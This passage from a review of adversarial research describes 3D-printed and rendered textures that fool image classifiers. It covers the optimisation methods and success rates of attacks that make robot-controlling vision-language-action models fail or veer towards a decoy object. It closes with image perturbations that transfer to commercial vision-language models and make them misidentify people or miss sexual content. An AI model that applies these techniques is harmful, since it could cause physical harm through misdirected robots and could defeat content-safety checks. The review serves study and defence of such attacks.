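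A stronger penalty for visible change also lowers the success rate. With a penalty ten times weaker, most of the eleven networks gave the target label in more than 80% of renderings; with one ten times stronger, the lowest rate was still above 30%. The paper describes TT3D's textures as meaningful patterns rather than noise. Standard measures of image similarity place them closer to the originals than the direct attack's textures, but this comparison favours TT3D because the direct attack had no limit on its colours.

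### Twenty printed objects

Huang and colleagues printed ten objects designed to fool each source model. They filmed each object against three backgrounds, slowly circling it with a smartphone and collecting 200 video frames per background. The table gives the share of frames that received the target label.

| Printed objects made against | Classifier tested | Background 1 | Background 2 | Background 3 |
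|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | ResNet-101 | 81.3% | 76.5% | 91.6% |
| | Swin-B | 71.8% | 63.2% | 68.6% |
| | InceptionV3 | 49.3% | 47.7% | 69.6% |
| | VGG-16 | 31.3% | 21.4% | 29.6% |
| DenseNet-121 | DenseNet-121 | 79.3% | 83.3% | 84.5% |
| | InceptionV3 | 32.2% | 34.9% | 37.5% |

The twenty printed objects fooled their source models about as often as the turtle did, and they were tested against backgrounds other than the plain white used in the optimisation. Changing the background shifted the success rate by up to 15 points but never came close to removing the effect. This helps show how much the effect depends on the background, which the turtle's photographs left open.

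Against unseen networks, the average was 51.6% for the objects made against ResNet-101 and 38.1% for those made against DenseNet-121. Results depended heavily on the network. VGG-16 assigned the target label to 58.3% of the renderings of the ResNet-101 objects, but to about 27% of the frames showing the printed objects. An attacker who could not test the target network in advance would not know which result to expect.

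Each percentage comes from 2,000 frames, but the frames show only ten objects, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Huang and colleagues do not report how much the results varied between printed objects. If they varied as much as the results for Athalye and colleagues' simulated objects, with a standard deviation of about 22 points, an average over ten objects would be uncertain by about 13 points either way. The phone also circled each object without recording its underside.

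They reported no matching videos of unaltered prints, but this matters little when the target labels are random.

### Robots that turn pictures into movements

A vision-language-action (VLA) model controls a robot directly. At each step it receives a camera image and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs the arm's next small movement, including whether to open or close the gripper. The cycle then repeats with a new image, often for hundreds of steps.

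The model outputs movements rather than a label that an attacker could change to "rifle". A texture can only alter those movements, and many alterations do no harm. If the hand drifts half a millimetre in the same direction at every step, it will be 5 cm off course after 100 steps, unless the model uses later pictures to correct the drift. A brief error may not matter while the arm is carrying an object, but the same error can make the gripper miss if it happens as the gripper closes. Researchers therefore count failed tasks, for much the same reason that Wang and colleagues counted missed stops as well as missed signs.

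*Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on robots and other machines that act in the physical world, describes how a misclassified object can lead to faulty reasoning, unsafe plans and dangerous actions. A vision-language-action (VLA) model combines these stages in one system, so it may have no separate planner or tracker to catch the error.

A moving robot also complicates EOT. With the turtle, the attacker chose the distribution of views in advance, and the texture had no influence on where the camera went. A robot with a camera on its wrist moves in response to what the camera records, so a change in the texture changes the later views. If $p_i(x)$ is the probability of view $i$ with texture $x$, and $L_i(x)$ is the attack's loss in that view, the gradient has two parts:

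$$\nabla_x \sum_i p_i(x) L_i(x) = \sum_i p_i(x) \nabla_x L_i(x) + \sum_i L_i(x) \nabla_x p_i(x)$$

EOT estimates the first sum. The second describes how the texture affects the robot's path, and standard simulators do not provide a gradient for it.

Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Patch*, use only the first sum but update the views each round. They let the simulated robot move for ten steps with the current texture in place, then average the gradients over the views it encounters. Their robot has learned to reach for a can of tomato soup without written instructions. The attacker places a mustard bottle nearby, with a texture that draws the hand towards the bottle and keeps the bottle in view.

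The hand starts between 25 and 80 cm from the bottle, so the bottle's apparent size can vary more than threefold, compared with about 20% in the turtle's optimisation. Lu and colleagues' 2017 work on stop signs had suggested that each perturbation works best at a particular distance. Lee and colleagues try to combine several scales in one texture by beginning with distant views, where only coarse patterns show, and gradually moving to closer ones, where fine detail matters.

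Lee and colleagues distinguish runs in which the robot fails to reach the can from runs in which it goes to the bottle. They start every test from a position where the robot succeeds without the attack, so its ordinary failures do not inflate the result.

### Textures on the objects a robot handles

In April 2026, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Tex3D*, applied the idea to VLA models. (This is a different Chen from ShapeShifter's.) They put the texture on an object that the robot has to handle. Their simulator, MuJoCo, computes the physics and draws the scene but gives no gradient for an object's colours. They therefore draw the object a second time in a differentiable renderer, with the same pose, camera and lighting, and paste it into the simulator's picture:

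$$O = m \odot F(x) + (1 - m) \odot B$$

Here $F(x)$ is the rendered object with texture $x$, $B$ is the simulator's picture, $\odot$ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and the mask $m$ is one where the object appears and zero elsewhere. The background is a full scene with a robot and a table, whereas the turtle was rendered against a solid colour. Replacing the simulator's object with the rendered one, without an attack, raised one model's failure rate by at most 1.2 percentage points, so the replacement caused few failures by itself.

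The untargeted attack looks for a texture that changes the robot's movements as much as possible:

$$\max_x \sum_t w_t \, \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \big\lVert \pi(O_{t,m}(x), \ell) - a^{*}_{t,m} \big\rVert_2$$

Here $\pi$ is the model, $\ell$ is the instruction, $M$ is the number of views sampled at each time, and $a^{*}_{t,m}$ is the movement the model would make at time $t$ in view $m$ if the object had its original texture. For the physical tests, Chen and colleagues add EOT with random changes of pose, viewpoint, distance, brightness, contrast and blur.

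The weights $w_t$ emphasize moments when the scene changes quickly or abruptly, such as when the gripper grasps the object. For one model, the average failure rate was already 82.1% when every moment counted equally, and the weights raised it to 88.1%, so most of the effect did not depend on emphasizing those moments.

The program assigns a colour to each corner of the mesh and blends the colours in between, because Chen and colleagues found that optimising every texel tends to overfit to one model. Huang and colleagues had attributed the same problem to changing corner colours directly. Both explanations can be right, because corner colours give an attacker less freedom than a detailed texture but more than TT3D's shared parameters.

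### Failed tasks in simulation and on a real arm

Chen and colleagues tested four VLA models on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four groups of tasks, and ran each task 50 times. The table gives the average failure rate across the four groups. For the recoloured objects, it gives the range of these averages across the four colours used (green, red, yellow and blue).

| Model | Original texture | Recoloured | Random noise | Tex3D, untargeted | Tex3D, targeted |
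|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 24.1% | 27.0–30.1% | 31.1% | 88.1% | 90.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 6.8–8.8% | 6.5% | 76.0% | 79.3% |
| π0 | 4.6% | – | 10.7% | 71.8% | 73.3% |
| π0.5 | 2.8% | – | 7.4% | 69.3% | 71.2% |

In the control tests, recolouring an object or covering it with noise raised the failure rate by at most about 7 percentage points on average, while the optimised textures raised it by more than 60, so an unfamiliar appearance alone does not explain the failures. The paper's highest failure rate, 96.7%, was for OpenVLA on one group of tasks, which it failed 15.6% of the time with the original texture.

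The targeted attack is meant to steer the gripper towards an alternative target, but the last column counts every failure, including a robot that simply drops the object. Chen and colleagues report that the robot's movements were close to the ones they wanted, differing by 0.018 to 0.037 on average, depending on the model. They do not give the share of runs in which the robot completed the attacker's alternative action, which would be the nearest equivalent to the turtle's 82%.

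JPEG compression, blur, added noise and reduced colour depth barely lowered the failure rate, leaving it at around 87%. Lu and colleagues had seen a similar result on a small scale in 2017, when shrinking and enlarging a picture failed to remove perturbations designed to work from many views.

The textures also transferred to other models, though less well to those from different families. A texture made against OpenVLA caused its close relative OpenVLA-OFT to fail in about 67% of runs. π0 failed in about 40% of runs and π0.5 in about 32%, still far above their failure rates with the original textures. These results are all from simulation.

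For the physical test, Chen and colleagues used a Franka Emika Panda arm with a single camera. They printed ordinary and adversarial versions of the objects and ran each task 100 times. With the objects in several positions, the adversarial textures led to failure rates of 66.8% to 67.6%. Flat printed patches, the usual alternative, led to rates of 40.8% to 50.8%, or 49.8% to 56.6% when the researchers optimised them with EOT.

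The main text gives no failure rate for the real arm with unaltered objects, so we can't tell exactly how many failures the texture caused, but the patch results allow a rough estimate. In the position where the patches worked least well, the robot failed about 41% of the time with them. If the patches did not improve its performance, it would have failed at most that often without an attack, and the texture raised the failure rate there by at least 26 percentage points. This is a substantial increase, but much less certain than the simulated one of more than 60 points.

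The next table sets both works beside the turtle.

| | labsix's turtle and baseball | Huang and colleagues' TT3D | Chen and colleagues' Tex3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker knows | All of InceptionV3 | All of one classifier, but not the ten others | All of one VLA model; separate simulated tests on unseen models |
| What the attacker alters | Texture | Texture and, slightly, shape | Texture |
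| Target | One image classifier | Eleven image classifiers | Four VLA models that control robots |
| Measure of success | Share of views with the chosen label | Share of views with the chosen label | Share of attempts in which the robot fails its task |
| Physical evidence | 2 objects, 100 photographs each: 82% and 59% | 20 objects, 200 frames each on three backgrounds: 76–92% on the source model, 21–90% on unseen ones | Printed objects and one robot arm, 100 attempts per task: about 67% failed |

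The percentages in the last row do not form a ranking, because a robot can also fail without any attack.

### Vision-language models of 2025 and 2026

Many current systems describe pictures in free text instead of choosing a label from a fixed list. Nobody appears to have published a test of the turtle, or of a similar printed object, on a general vision-language model released in 2025 or 2026, though a small study would be easy to miss. Without such a test, it is not possible to say whether these models would be fooled.

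Huang and colleagues showed BLIP, an older model that writes captions, renderings of 100 objects on a white background, with three views of each. They counted a success when the caption contained the target label, which happened in 32.3% of cases. They did not repeat the caption test with the printed objects.

Kong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, used a renderer to cover whole cars with textures designed to mislead Dolphins, a vision-language model for driving. They designed the textures to make the model's internal description of the picture differ as much as possible from its description of an unpainted car, rather than to produce a particular answer. In simulation, the textures caused wrong answers about planning in 78% of cases, about predicted movements in 56%, and about what was in the scene in 28%. A random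 texture caused no wrong answers by the same measure, although it changed their wording.

In *AdvDreamer Unveils*, Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2024) reproduced their attack physically against vision-language models, but they searched for harmful changes in how an object sits in the scene and did not optimise its texture.

Attacks on newer models use digital images. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, altered image files to mislead GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 without access to their parameters. *Laundering AI Authority* reports that perturbations computed against public image models also transfer to GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.2. In its tests, attacks that tried to make a model misidentify a person or overlook sexual content had success rates of 22% to 100% across six models.
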